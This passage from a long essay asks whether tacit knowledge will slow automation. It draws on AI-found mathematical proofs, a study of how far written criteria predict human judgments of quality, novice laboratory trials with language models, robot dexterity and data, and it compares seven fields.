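3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they care about. Only that decision depends on expert judgment.

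The certificate shows that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. Romero (2026) writes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, which passed 250,000 pages before he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". No program can check whether an explanation is good. That depends on what mathematicians find clear, surprising or elegant, the kind of judgment Poincaré thought nobody could formulate.

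### Three ways to predict what people will like

In October 2026 Spangher and colleagues measured how much of such judgment people can put into words. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields: mathematics, programming, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments were things people had already done, such as voting for an answer on a mathematics forum, accepting a paper for a conference or choosing a story for a prize. This gave them 42 prediction tasks, such as guessing which answers got the most votes.

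For each task they built up to three predictors:

- **Programs.** A language model writes short programs that test the text, for example for correct formulas. These stand for everything that a computer can check by a fixed rule.
- **Programs and written criteria.** Algorithms look at examples and propose criteria in words, such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument". A language model then scores every text on each criterion, and a further model combines these scores with the programs' results.
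- **Examples.** A language model trains directly on the texts and on what people decided about them. It usually gets the scores from the other two predictors as well.

The researchers then tested the predictors on texts they had kept out of training. They also tried to remove cues that predict success but are unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted.

The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. These are the results for votes on answers at Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site:

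| Predictor | Score | Share of the trained model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0% |
| Programs | 0.575 | 40% |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.640 | 74% |
| Model trained on examples | 0.688 | 100% |

The verifiability gap measures what people can say but a program cannot check. It is the gain from adding written criteria to programs, 0.640 − 0.575 = 0.065. The articulability gap measures what a model can learn from examples but the written criteria do not predict. It is the further gain from training on examples, 0.688 − 0.640 = 0.048. To compare tasks, the researchers divide the articulability gap by the trained model's gain over guessing, which gives 0.048 / 0.188 = 26%.

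So written criteria miss about a quarter of what the trained model could predict about these votes. But even the trained model ranks the more popular answer first only 69% of the time. Much of the remaining error may come from chance, individual taste, or things outside the text.

Correctness was a poor predictor of which answer the person asking would accept. Programs that tested for it scored at most 0.55 on that task, while the best written criteria scored about 0.65. Perhaps most answers on the site are correct anyway, so the choice depends on something else. Whatever the reason, the easy check that worked so well for finding proofs is little help in predicting which explanation a reader will prefer.

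### Results by field

The gaps vary widely. These averages cover 19 of the tasks:

| Field | Average articulability gap | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 39% | 36–42% |
| Fiction | 39% | 34–44% |
| Humour | 15% | 13–19% |
| Programming | 14% | 8–28% |
| Comments on proposed regulations | 14% | 12–15% |
| Mathematics | 12% | 5–26% |
| Press releases | 11% | one task |

Spangher and colleagues give the range for mathematics as 8 to 26%. Their appendix also includes a task based on competition solutions, where the gap is only 5%.

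Written criteria such as "misdirection/reveal" captured about 85% of what the trained model could predict about votes for jokes. This was surprising, because writers on comedy usually insist that nobody can explain a joke. Programs captured much less than the criteria did, so humour seems easy to describe but hard to check mechanically.

In programming, the widest gap was 28%, on whether a project's maintainers would merge a proposed change. The gap for answers on the programming site Stack Overflow was 8 to 12%. The difference is consistent with maintainers having special knowledge of their own projects, though some of that knowledge may be project-specific facts that somebody could have written down.

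The figure for fiction is less reliable than it looks. It averages only two tasks, both based on anonymous readers' choices, and in one of them the language model may simply have scored the criteria badly. For an annual list of the best very short stories, which editors choose, training on examples did no better than written criteria.

### Why more judges might mean a wider gap

Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be wider when more people contributed to each judgment (correlation of 0.46). Crowd votes were the hardest to capture in written criteria, and the choices of expert judges and editors were the easiest. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which exists only in a community's changing practice.

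Mathematics Stack Exchange seems to illustrate the pattern well, but Stack Overflow, which works in the same way, does not. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, the gap was 8% when the person who asked the question chose the answer, 10% when someone offering a bonus for a good answer chose, and 26% when the whole community voted. On Stack Overflow, the gap was 12% for the person asking and 8% for the community.

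There are other explanations. According to the paper's appendix, the number of judges mostly reflects the type of judgment, since crowds vote and single editors pick winners. The average gap also differed between whole works such as stories and papers (30%) and answers to a question someone had posed (13%). This difference could explain part of the pattern, but the researchers noticed it only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

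Some of what looks like unstated taste may also be disagreement between groups. Suppose moderators on one forum delete posts with jokes and moderators on another delete posts without them. Each group could state its rule in a sentence, but jokes would not help predict deletions if the two forums were pooled. Something similar happened with moderators' decisions on four discussion forums, where programs and written criteria scored 0.606 on the pooled forums but 0.837 on the books forum alone. Splitting eight other tasks by subfield did not close their gaps, so disagreement between groups can't be the whole explanation.

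### What written criteria miss

The researchers tested whether they had missed the right criteria by searching until new ones stopped helping. For votes on short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the trend pointed to a ceiling of 0.668. The trained model scored 0.792, or about 0.73 after allowing for irrelevant cues. Using a better language model to apply the criteria would have added at most about 0.03.

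In four tasks, however, undiscovered criteria could still close the gap. One of these tasks is choosing papers for special presentation at a conference, which contributes to the high average for academic papers.

No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. An expert's list might be better than one that algorithms put together, though there is some reason to doubt it would be much better. Spangher and colleagues cite a 1999 study of medical examinations in which experienced doctors scored higher than trainees on overall ratings but lower on checklists. The checklists evidently left out whatever the examiners valued in an experienced doctor.

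This is a problem for developers who train models with rubrics, as they do for much office work. In one experiment, researchers generated 18 responses to each prompt and ranked them alongside human responses, once by written criteria and once with a model trained on examples. The model's top-ranked response beat about 70% of the responses on the written criteria, while the top response on the written criteria beat only about 60% in the model's ranking. Choosing by examples therefore lost less of what the criteria measure than choosing by criteria lost of the qualities they miss. Nobody in the study judged these responses, and the researchers did not train a model on either ranking, so the effect on a finished product is still a guess.

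The articulability gap is also evidence against the expectation that tacit judgment will resist automation, because a gap exists only where a machine has learned something that the written criteria left out. When the trained model and the criteria gave different predictions of which paper was most likely to be highly cited, the model was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted mathematics answers, it was right 1.4 times as often. The trained model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and on some tasks, including predicting votes for short stories, it was still improving when the training data ran out. A wide gap is therefore a reason to collect examples instead of writing rules. It doesn't measure how far people are ahead of machines, because it leaves out anything the trained model also failed to learn.

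### Whether the gaps are tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gaps are tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They ruled out other explanations, including poor criteria, weak grading and texts the models had already seen, so tacit knowledge remains one possible explanation, alongside any that nobody has thought of yet. They also did not separate knowledge that lies in the body from knowledge that lies in a community.

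The gap for citations shows why the caution is justified. The researchers gave the criteria-based predictor information on how often the most similar papers had been cited, and this closed 46% of the gap without any new criteria. Much of the gap apparently reflected knowledge of what else had been published, which anyone could look up, rather than unstated taste. The same kind of information about similar jokes made no difference in predicting votes for jokes.

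People who read the texts with the widest gaps could often say what the texts had in common: clear writing, an unexpected turn or a new idea. It was difficult to define clarity or novelty precisely enough for a language model to score them.

Spangher and colleagues speculate that AI may never surpass people in fields such as creative writing, because readers partly value the sense that a person is sharing something with them. That may be true, but their data can't establish it, because they measured how well a model predicts people's choices, not how well it writes. Where the model predicted those choices, it had learned part of the taste that the criteria failed to capture, and developers could use such a model to train another to write.

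## Laboratory skills and robots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but could hardly give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. If it still holds, the tacit skill most likely to resist automation for decades is the somatic, or bodily, kind that plumbers, nurses and laboratory technicians use.

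Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving how animals see and move for a very long time, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. If a skill is harder to copy the longer it has evolved, the skills that feel effortless should be the hardest to engineer. These skills are also largely unconscious, so nobody can state their rules.

The explanation has a mixed record as a forecast. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, but by 2014 a Facebook neural network did it about as well as people on a standard test. Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and doesn't predict which ones will be hard. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the pattern in the tasks they do discuss may not hold for tasks in general.

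### Whether words can carry a manual skill

In the 1970s, Harry Collins studied the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. It was cheap and looked simple to build, yet nobody Collins visited had built one without talking to someone who had a working one. He reported in 1974 that it didn't help to talk to people who knew the design but had never got a laser working. Contact with a successful builder often had to last a long time, and some scientists failed even then. Collins later watched a physicist who had already built one laser struggle to get a second to work.

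This is weaker evidence about manual skill than it first appears, because the builders mostly lacked facts, such as how short a certain lead had to be. Once somebody had noticed such a fact, they could state it in a sentence.

A dispute over sapphire is a similar case. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) recounts how physicists in Moscow claimed to have measured the quality of sapphire with a precision that American and British laboratories could not reproduce, which bred mistrust. A group in Glasgow reproduced the measurement in 1999, after working side by side with a Russian colleague. According to Collins, one trick was to grease the thread that held the crystal by running it across the bridge of the nose. That instruction can be written down, but applying the right amount of grease takes practice.

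### A trial with 153 beginners

Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not from reading. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a language model could help people without a mentor.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practice in the techniques involved. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet with AI blocked. Neither group received any laboratory training beyond safety. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial. The staff who judged the results did not know which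 group a sample came from.

| Share who succeeded | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people finished the three core tasks, so the result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

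The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates among all participants narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the four tasks after the first, and all but one were reached by a larger share of the AI group, so the models seem to have helped people start and progress further. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with a small harm but not with a very large benefit.

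Experts had expected more. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of participants would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%.

They had some reason for optimism. One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Language models also help beginners a great deal with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models beat those without on seven of eight biology benchmarks, although the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

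But the trial also counts against the view that laboratory skill requires a mentor. People usually learn from someone experienced how to keep cells free of contamination and judge the cells' health by eye. More than half of the beginners with neither a mentor nor AI managed it. Both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource, which suggests that people can learn a good deal of manual skill from video even where text fails.

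### Wrong advice and clumsy hands

Many of the failures came from the choice of materials rather than from manual work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One core task began with a choice of materials and method that a person could work out entirely on a screen. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench among those with a real chance was 41% (12/29).

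The 41% may overstate the beginners' manual skill, since people who chose correctly were probably more able in general. Even so, of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 ended with a choice that would have failed however skilled they were with their hands. The models had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

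No later trial has settled how much difference that makes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies but includes none done in a laboratory with newer models. Trials are slow compared with AI development. A co-author writing for METR (2026) notes that AI companies released four new leading models while this trial was running, and proposes a new trial every six months.

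The UK's AI Security Institute was more impressed by AI's help in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult procedure, and that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, models were already strong at writing plans, and the second finding doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without AI. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

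Manual technique may be the easier part of laboratory skill for a person to learn. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) estimates that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented takes years. That requires judgment, and AI is still poor at a related kind of judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best agent met 40.8% of the criteria drawn from the laboratory's decisions. A one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to use it.

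This judgment matters for beginners too, but it leaves records that a model could learn from. Movement is different because a language model has no hands, so a robot has to learn the bench work before AI can take it over. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

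### How robots learn a movement

Engineers have four main ways to teach a robot, and usually combine them.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The operator might repeat a 20-second action several hundred times. A neural network is then trained to predict the operator's next movement from each image. In the simplest version, training reduces the square of the difference between the predicted and actual movements. If the operator moved the gripper 3 centimetres to the left and the network predicted 1 centimetre, the error is (3 − 1)² = 4. This method fails when two different movements would work. If operators go around a cup on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the prediction with the lowest error is the average, which runs straight into the cup. Newer models learn the range of possible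 movements and pick one of them.

Video of people working is far cheaper, because it needs no robot. Tesla moved to this method in 2025. Its workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. The software has to estimate where the hands are and translate their movements to a robot with a different body.

In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once and fall over without breaking anything. Engineers vary the friction, object weights and motor strength so that the robots do not rely on one unrealistic setting. This has worked well for walking. Simulators are less accurate for cloth, liquids and fingers, where a small error in modelling contact changes the outcome.

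Finally, a real robot can learn by trial and error, but a person or a machine has to score each attempt and put the towel back for the next one. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that such practice, along with human corrections, had more than doubled its robots' output on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

### The shortage of robot data

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 750 million hours, or 86,000 years, to read them. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, in 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or just over a year. In November 2025 another American company, Generalist, had 270,000 hours, or 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would need more than 1,400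 years to reach 750 million hours.

The comparison is crude. An hour of video contains much more information than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Developers also usually build robot models on a model that has already learned from text and images what a dishwasher is and where the plates go. Nobody knows how many more hours a robot needs.

The gap could also close quickly if robots became useful enough to sell. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would take 29 years to collect 750 million hours. A million robots would take less than five months. Waymo's cars improved this way, by collecting data on rare situations as they drove. But a car that needs a safety driver still gives its passenger a ride, whereas a household robot that needs a person to operate it is hardly worth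 buying, so its maker has to pay for most of the early data.

### Why touch is hard to record

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, argues that more video won't solve the problem because it is the wrong data. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built robots for decades. His case goes roughly like this:

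1. Neural networks did learn speech, images and text from huge numbers of examples.
2. In each of those fields, engineers already knew how to record the signal and keep the parts that people need. Telephone companies, for instance, had worked out how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it or play it back.
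4. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch.
5. So a network that learns from video of hands lacks the information it needs.

The evidence for the fourth step is good. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one broad class, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a film from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops a match, fumbles with others and takes four times as long.

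She does still light it, though badly, using sight, the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. Surgeons are a stronger counterexample to the fifth step. For over twenty years they operated through da Vinci robots that gave them almost no sense of force, and they learned to judge how tight a stitch was by looking at the tissue. They grew up with a normal sense of touch, so they may have been relying on what it had taught them. But their work shows that a machine can do very fine manipulation without a sense of touch if whatever controls it is good enough.

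Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most training produces a rule that turns what the robot senses now into what it does now. People seem to follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust each stage as they go.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect machines within decades that can simply replace people at manual work, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported him making the same criticism in February. This is the most direct support from a leading roboticist for the claim that bodily skill will hold automation back for decades. However, Brooks has a commercial interest, as his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. He is also a contrarian by method. In *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*,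 Fernholz recalls Brooks saying that he looks for an assumption everyone shares and then negates it.

### The reply from robot builders

In his essay, Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of fifteen household challenges that an eight-year-old could do, including hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Holson said that robots trained by teleoperation had no sense of touch, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and were accurate only to within about 1 to 3 centimetres.

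Physical Intelligence tried tasks from the list three months later. After training on a few hours of extra data for each task, its robots opened a self-closing door and went through it, used a key, and washed a greasy pan. They had cameras and simple two-fingered grippers, with no touch sensors. They succeeded in about half of their attempts on average. They could not try the dress shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The same training failed when the company started from a model that had not been trained on robot data, so the earlier robot data from other tasks evidently helped.

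This is good evidence that robots can learn useful dexterity from cameras. It doesn't refute Brooks's claim about human-level dexterity, because half of the attempts failed and the robots were slow.

Other builders have partly conceded his point by adding touch. In October 2025 Figure, a maker of humanoid robots and one of his main targets, introduced a robot whose fingertips can sense a weight of three grams. In January 2026 it showed the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher without help, which took four minutes and 61 actions. Amazon had already put force sensors on Vulcan, a non-humanoid warehouse arm. In May 2025 it said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the kinds of items in its warehouses, at about the speed of its employees.

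A film of the robot performing 61 actions shows that it can succeed, but not how often. If it got each action right 99% of the time and could not recover from mistakes, it would finish the whole sequence only 54% of the time (0.99⁶¹). To finish 99 times in 100, it would have to get each action right 99.98% of the time. It would be better for the robot to notice a dropped plate and pick it up, as people do, and teaching robots to recover is one of the main reasons to let them practise.

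### What the companies promised

Tesla, Figure and the Norwegian-American company 1X all named 2025 as the year their robots would start to be useful.

| Company | Promise for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Several thousand Optimus robots built and doing useful work (Elon Musk, January 2025) | Omdia estimated about 150 robots. In January 2026 Musk said that they were not yet doing significant work in Tesla's factories. |
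| Figure | First tests in homes (Brett Adcock, its chief executive, February 2025) | In October Adcock said that the robot could not yet do housework unaided all day, and hoped for this in 2026. |
| 1X | Tests in a few hundred to a few thousand homes (Bernt Børnich, its chief executive, March 2025) | In October it began taking orders for delivery in 2026. |

Musk's January admission also confirms that he did not keep his July 2024 promise to have useful humanoid robots inside Tesla in 2025. Figure and 1X pushed back their goals by about a year, much as driverless-car companies did in the late 2010s.

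1X sells its robot, NEO, for $20,000, and an employee can control it remotely for chores it hasn't learned. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO in October 2025, a person operated it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The operator knew how to load a dishwasher, so the delay came from the robot's body and from controlling it at a distance. That supports Brooks, because a better AI model alone would not have fixed the delay.

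Humanoids have done better at factory and warehouse jobs with very little variety. Figure's robots worked for about eleven months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. They placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. In a Georgia warehouse, Agility's robot Digit had moved 100,000 plastic bins by November 2025. Both kinds of robot do a single step at a fixed station, which is close to what Autor called environmental control. Conventional industrial robots already do such work, and companies installed 542,000 of them in 2024.

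Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, set a slower schedule in January 2026. It plans to have humanoids sort parts at its Georgia car plant from 2028 and assemble components from 2030. Hyundai would both build and use the robots, so it has good reason to be realistic about the dates, though they could slip like the others.

### Whether AI needs a model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, whose neural networks read bank cheques in the 1990s, thinks there is a more fundamental problem than missing touch data. He argues that a language model cannot plan physical actions well because it lacks a world model, an internal model for predicting the results of its actions. For example, people know before they tip a glass that the water will spill.

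LeCun supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes). That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and the child has learned to clear a table. LeCun infers that the physical world is learnable from a manageable amount of data, but that text is the wrong kind.

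LeCun has overstated the limits of text before. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a distant successor to GPT-3 would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move. But saying that the object will move is much easier than pushing a table without spilling the coffee, and LeCun may well be right about the limits of text for that kind of skill.

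His argument has less force against the robots now in development, since their models learn from images and movements as well as text. His own group at Meta provided some evidence that watching helps. In June 2025 it trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video to predict what happens next in general terms instead of pixel by pixel. After further training on only 62 hours of robot data, the model could plan how to pick up and put down unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never seen, and it succeeded in about 65% to 80% of attempts.

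LeCun and Brooks disagree about video. Both think the humanoid companies have promised too much, but Brooks holds that visual data leaves out what dexterity needs, while LeCun expects a machine to learn a great deal by watching, if developers give up predicting words. Picking up a block is too easy a task to show which of them is right. LeCun, who left Meta to start a company that builds world models, also expects progress much sooner than Brooks does. In January 2025 he expected a new kind of AI to replace today's language models within three to five years, and thought the coming decade might be the decade of robotics.

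## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

AI now finds proofs that mathematicians could not, although mathematical intuition seemed to be one of the hardest human skills to automate. Meanwhile, robots are still slow at the seemingly easy task of loading a dishwasher. The table compares the seven cases on features that might explain such differences. In the last column, "so far" means machines did not yet do the work reliably in December 2026.

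| Case | Kind of tacit or local knowledge | Records of experts at work | Quick check of success | Cost of an error | Does the knowledge change? | What else comes with the task | Years since the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Somatic; collective for local customs | Yes, from sensors | Yes for ordinary traffic, no for rare crashes | Up to death | Slowly | Very little | 5 to a first public service; 11 so far for driving anywhere |
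| Radiology | Somatic (a trained eye) | Yes, scans with reports | Partly, from biopsies and later scans | Up to death | Slowly | Procedures, advice to doctors, legal responsibility | 9 to replacing much of a second reader's work; 10 so far for the rest |
| Support and tutoring | Mostly relational | Yes, chats | Days for support, months for tutoring | Usually low | Often for products, slowly for teaching | Authority to offer a solution; a pupil's trust | 3 so far |
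| Software | Relational and local | Code yes, reasons often no | Yes for tests, slower for review | Low to very high | Constantly | Deciding what to build; review | About 1 for most code at the leading AI companies |
| Office work | Local and collective | Documents yes, reasons often no | Seldom | Low to high | Constantly | Finding out what a client wants | 2 so far |
| Mathematics | Intuition; collective for taste | Proofs yes, failed attempts seldom | Yes | Almost none | Slowly | Choosing problems, explaining results | 2 for problems someone has stated precisely |
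| Robots | Somatic | Video yes, touch hardly | Yes, by eye | Broken plates to injuries | Slowly | Little in a factory, a lot in a home | 2 so far |

The last column depends heavily on which promise we count from. For robots, we count from Musk's promise of July 2024, but he had announced the robot in 2021. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. Counting from then, mathematics took almost seventy years. The promises also differ in scope. Musk promised cars that could drive themselves anywhere, while Amodei promised only that AI would write the code, so it is no surprise that Amodei's promise came true sooner.

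### Testing the argument one step at a time

The argument that tacit knowledge will hold back automation has four steps:

1. Experts cannot fully say how they do the task.
2. So nobody can write rules that would let a machine do it.
3. So a machine cannot acquire the skill.
4. So people will go on doing the task for decades.

Experts in all seven fields leave out much of what they know, though they could have said some of it. Cho and colleagues got a language model to put part of the tutors' know-how into words by giving it enough examples of what the tutors did.

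Written rules also seldom get far. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that writing more of them would never have helped, because the obstacle is the structure of the knowledge, not its volume. In skilled action, many quantities change together and affect one another. A driver turning left responds to an oncoming driver who is also responding to them, and separate if-then rules cannot capture this mutual adjustment.

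"Cannot" seems too strong, since enough rules can approximate any smooth relationship. But the number needed quickly becomes impractical. If a decision depends on ten quantities and the rules distinguish ten levels of each, there are ten billion possible rules. The practical result is the same whether rules cannot represent the relationship or too many are needed, and neither problem applies to a neural network, which can represent continuous relationships directly.

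The argument wrongly infers that a machine cannot acquire a skill because nobody can write down its rules. Machines learned from examples or practice what experts could not explain about driving, reading common kinds of scan, doing support work well and finding proofs. Polanyi would hardly have been surprised that a learner can do this. In a passage that Ide quotes, he describes an apprentice who watches a master and picks up rules "not explicitly known to the master himself".

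In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) define AI in a way that assumes this step fails. They sort work by whether it is manual or cognitive and by whether people can codify it. In their scheme, office software automates codifiable cognitive work, conventional robots automate codifiable manual work, and AI is the first technology to automate cognitive work that people can't codify. They suggest that robots controlled by AI may in future automate manual work that people can't codify.

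### What predicts slow progress better

The cases better fit a different argument, that machines will learn a task slowly if people leave no usable record of it and nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. Mathematics and software have good records and quick checks, and AI has advanced quickly in both. Robots lack records of touch to learn from, and nobody can quickly tell whether tutoring has worked.

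*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) applies similar reasoning to 17,951 tasks from an American database of occupations. A language model scored each task from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as whether a computer can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. A task's index is (average score − 1)/9 × 100, so an average of 5.5 gives an index of 50. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest mean index, 56.1, and construction had the lowest, 7.6. Across all tasks, the variety of situations a worker meets and the difficulty of checking the result lowered the scores most.

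The ranking fits the seven cases, but it is a forecast of what AI could learn, and nobody trained a model on the tasks to test it. Any task that needs a body scores zero on the index, so construction's low score is partly due to how the index is defined.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) separates how hard a task is to automate from how hard the result is to check. The first AI products to spread widely, it notes, produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. AI can write a long financial report cheaply, but checking it is slow, and Catalini, Hui and Wu worry that companies will use such work unchecked. Loading a dishwasher is hard to automate but easy to check, because anyone can see whether the plates are in. The paper's "Pure Tacit Zone" is work that is hard both to automate and to check. In the seven cases, only a few pieces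 of work seem to belong there, such as helping a pupil over a whole school year.

Two cases fit neither the original argument nor this replacement. Driving had excellent records, and ordinary traffic gave quick feedback, but a reliable service still took many years. The records and feedback were enough for a machine to learn to drive, but not to make it safe. Freelance projects progressed quickly even though no program can reliably judge a floor plan or an animation. In little more than a year, the best agents went from completing almost none of these projects to completing about two in five.

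*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that AI must improve slowly at work that is hard to check. It used thousands of workers' ratings of AI's output on tasks from the labour market. Newer models improved on older ones by a similar amount in most job families, although work in some families is surely much easier to check than in others. Skill learned where checks are easy may carry over to other work. So the lack of a record probably slows progress more than the lack of a quick check does.

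Quick checks also leave some work for people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort on the hardest projects as roughly H = (ν + c) · E, where E is the size of the project, ν is the share of it that is new and c is the effort of checking as a share of E. If a 100-hour project is 20% new and checking takes another 30%, people must put in 50 hours. Even if checking were perfect and took no effort, 20 hours would remain, because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the client wanted.

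### Three delays that look alike from outside

A promised machine may fail to appear for any of three reasons. Its developers may not yet have taught it the skill. It may have the skill but fail too often for its intended use. Or it may work well enough, but employers, customers and the law have not yet reorganised the work around it. Only the first is clearly evidence about tacit knowledge.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw similar distinctions in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, between the model's capabilities, the products built on it, the time users take to learn them, and changes to organisations and laws. Each has its own speed limit, so they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. Their example of an institutional delay is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

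This is how the longest delay since the promise seems to divide between the cases:

| Case | Longest delay | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Reaching reliability | Rare situations and proof of safety |
| Radiology | Reorganising work | Other duties, payment rules and liability |
| Support and tutoring | Probably reorganising work | Rules that limited what better advice could achieve |
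| Software | Reorganising work | Review, and deciding what to build |
| Office work | Acquiring the skill | Agents still fail most freelance projects |
| Mathematics | Acquiring the skill | Finding the proofs |
| Robots | Acquiring the skill | Touch, practice and better hands |

Some of these entries are close calls. A radiology model that loses accuracy at a new hospital has a reliability problem, and language models still lack the skill to diagnose many unusual cases. In office work, reliability may soon cause the longest delay, because someone has to check every report for the occasional serious mistake. The entry for tutoring is little more than a guess.

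In mathematics, there was almost no delay between AI gaining the skill and producing accepted results. A proof checker could verify the proofs, and nobody had to change how a hospital works or win a regulator's approval before a theorem could count as proved. This is a large part of why progress in mathematics looked so sudden, and few other jobs have the same advantage.

An AI system can be unreliable without lacking skill. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability into whether a system behaves the same way each time, how well it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are, all of which are independent of raw capability. Suppose two systems each succeed on 90% of customers' requests. One always fails on refunds, so the company can send refunds to a person. The other fails on a random tenth of requests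 without warning, so a person has to check everything and the company saves much less work.

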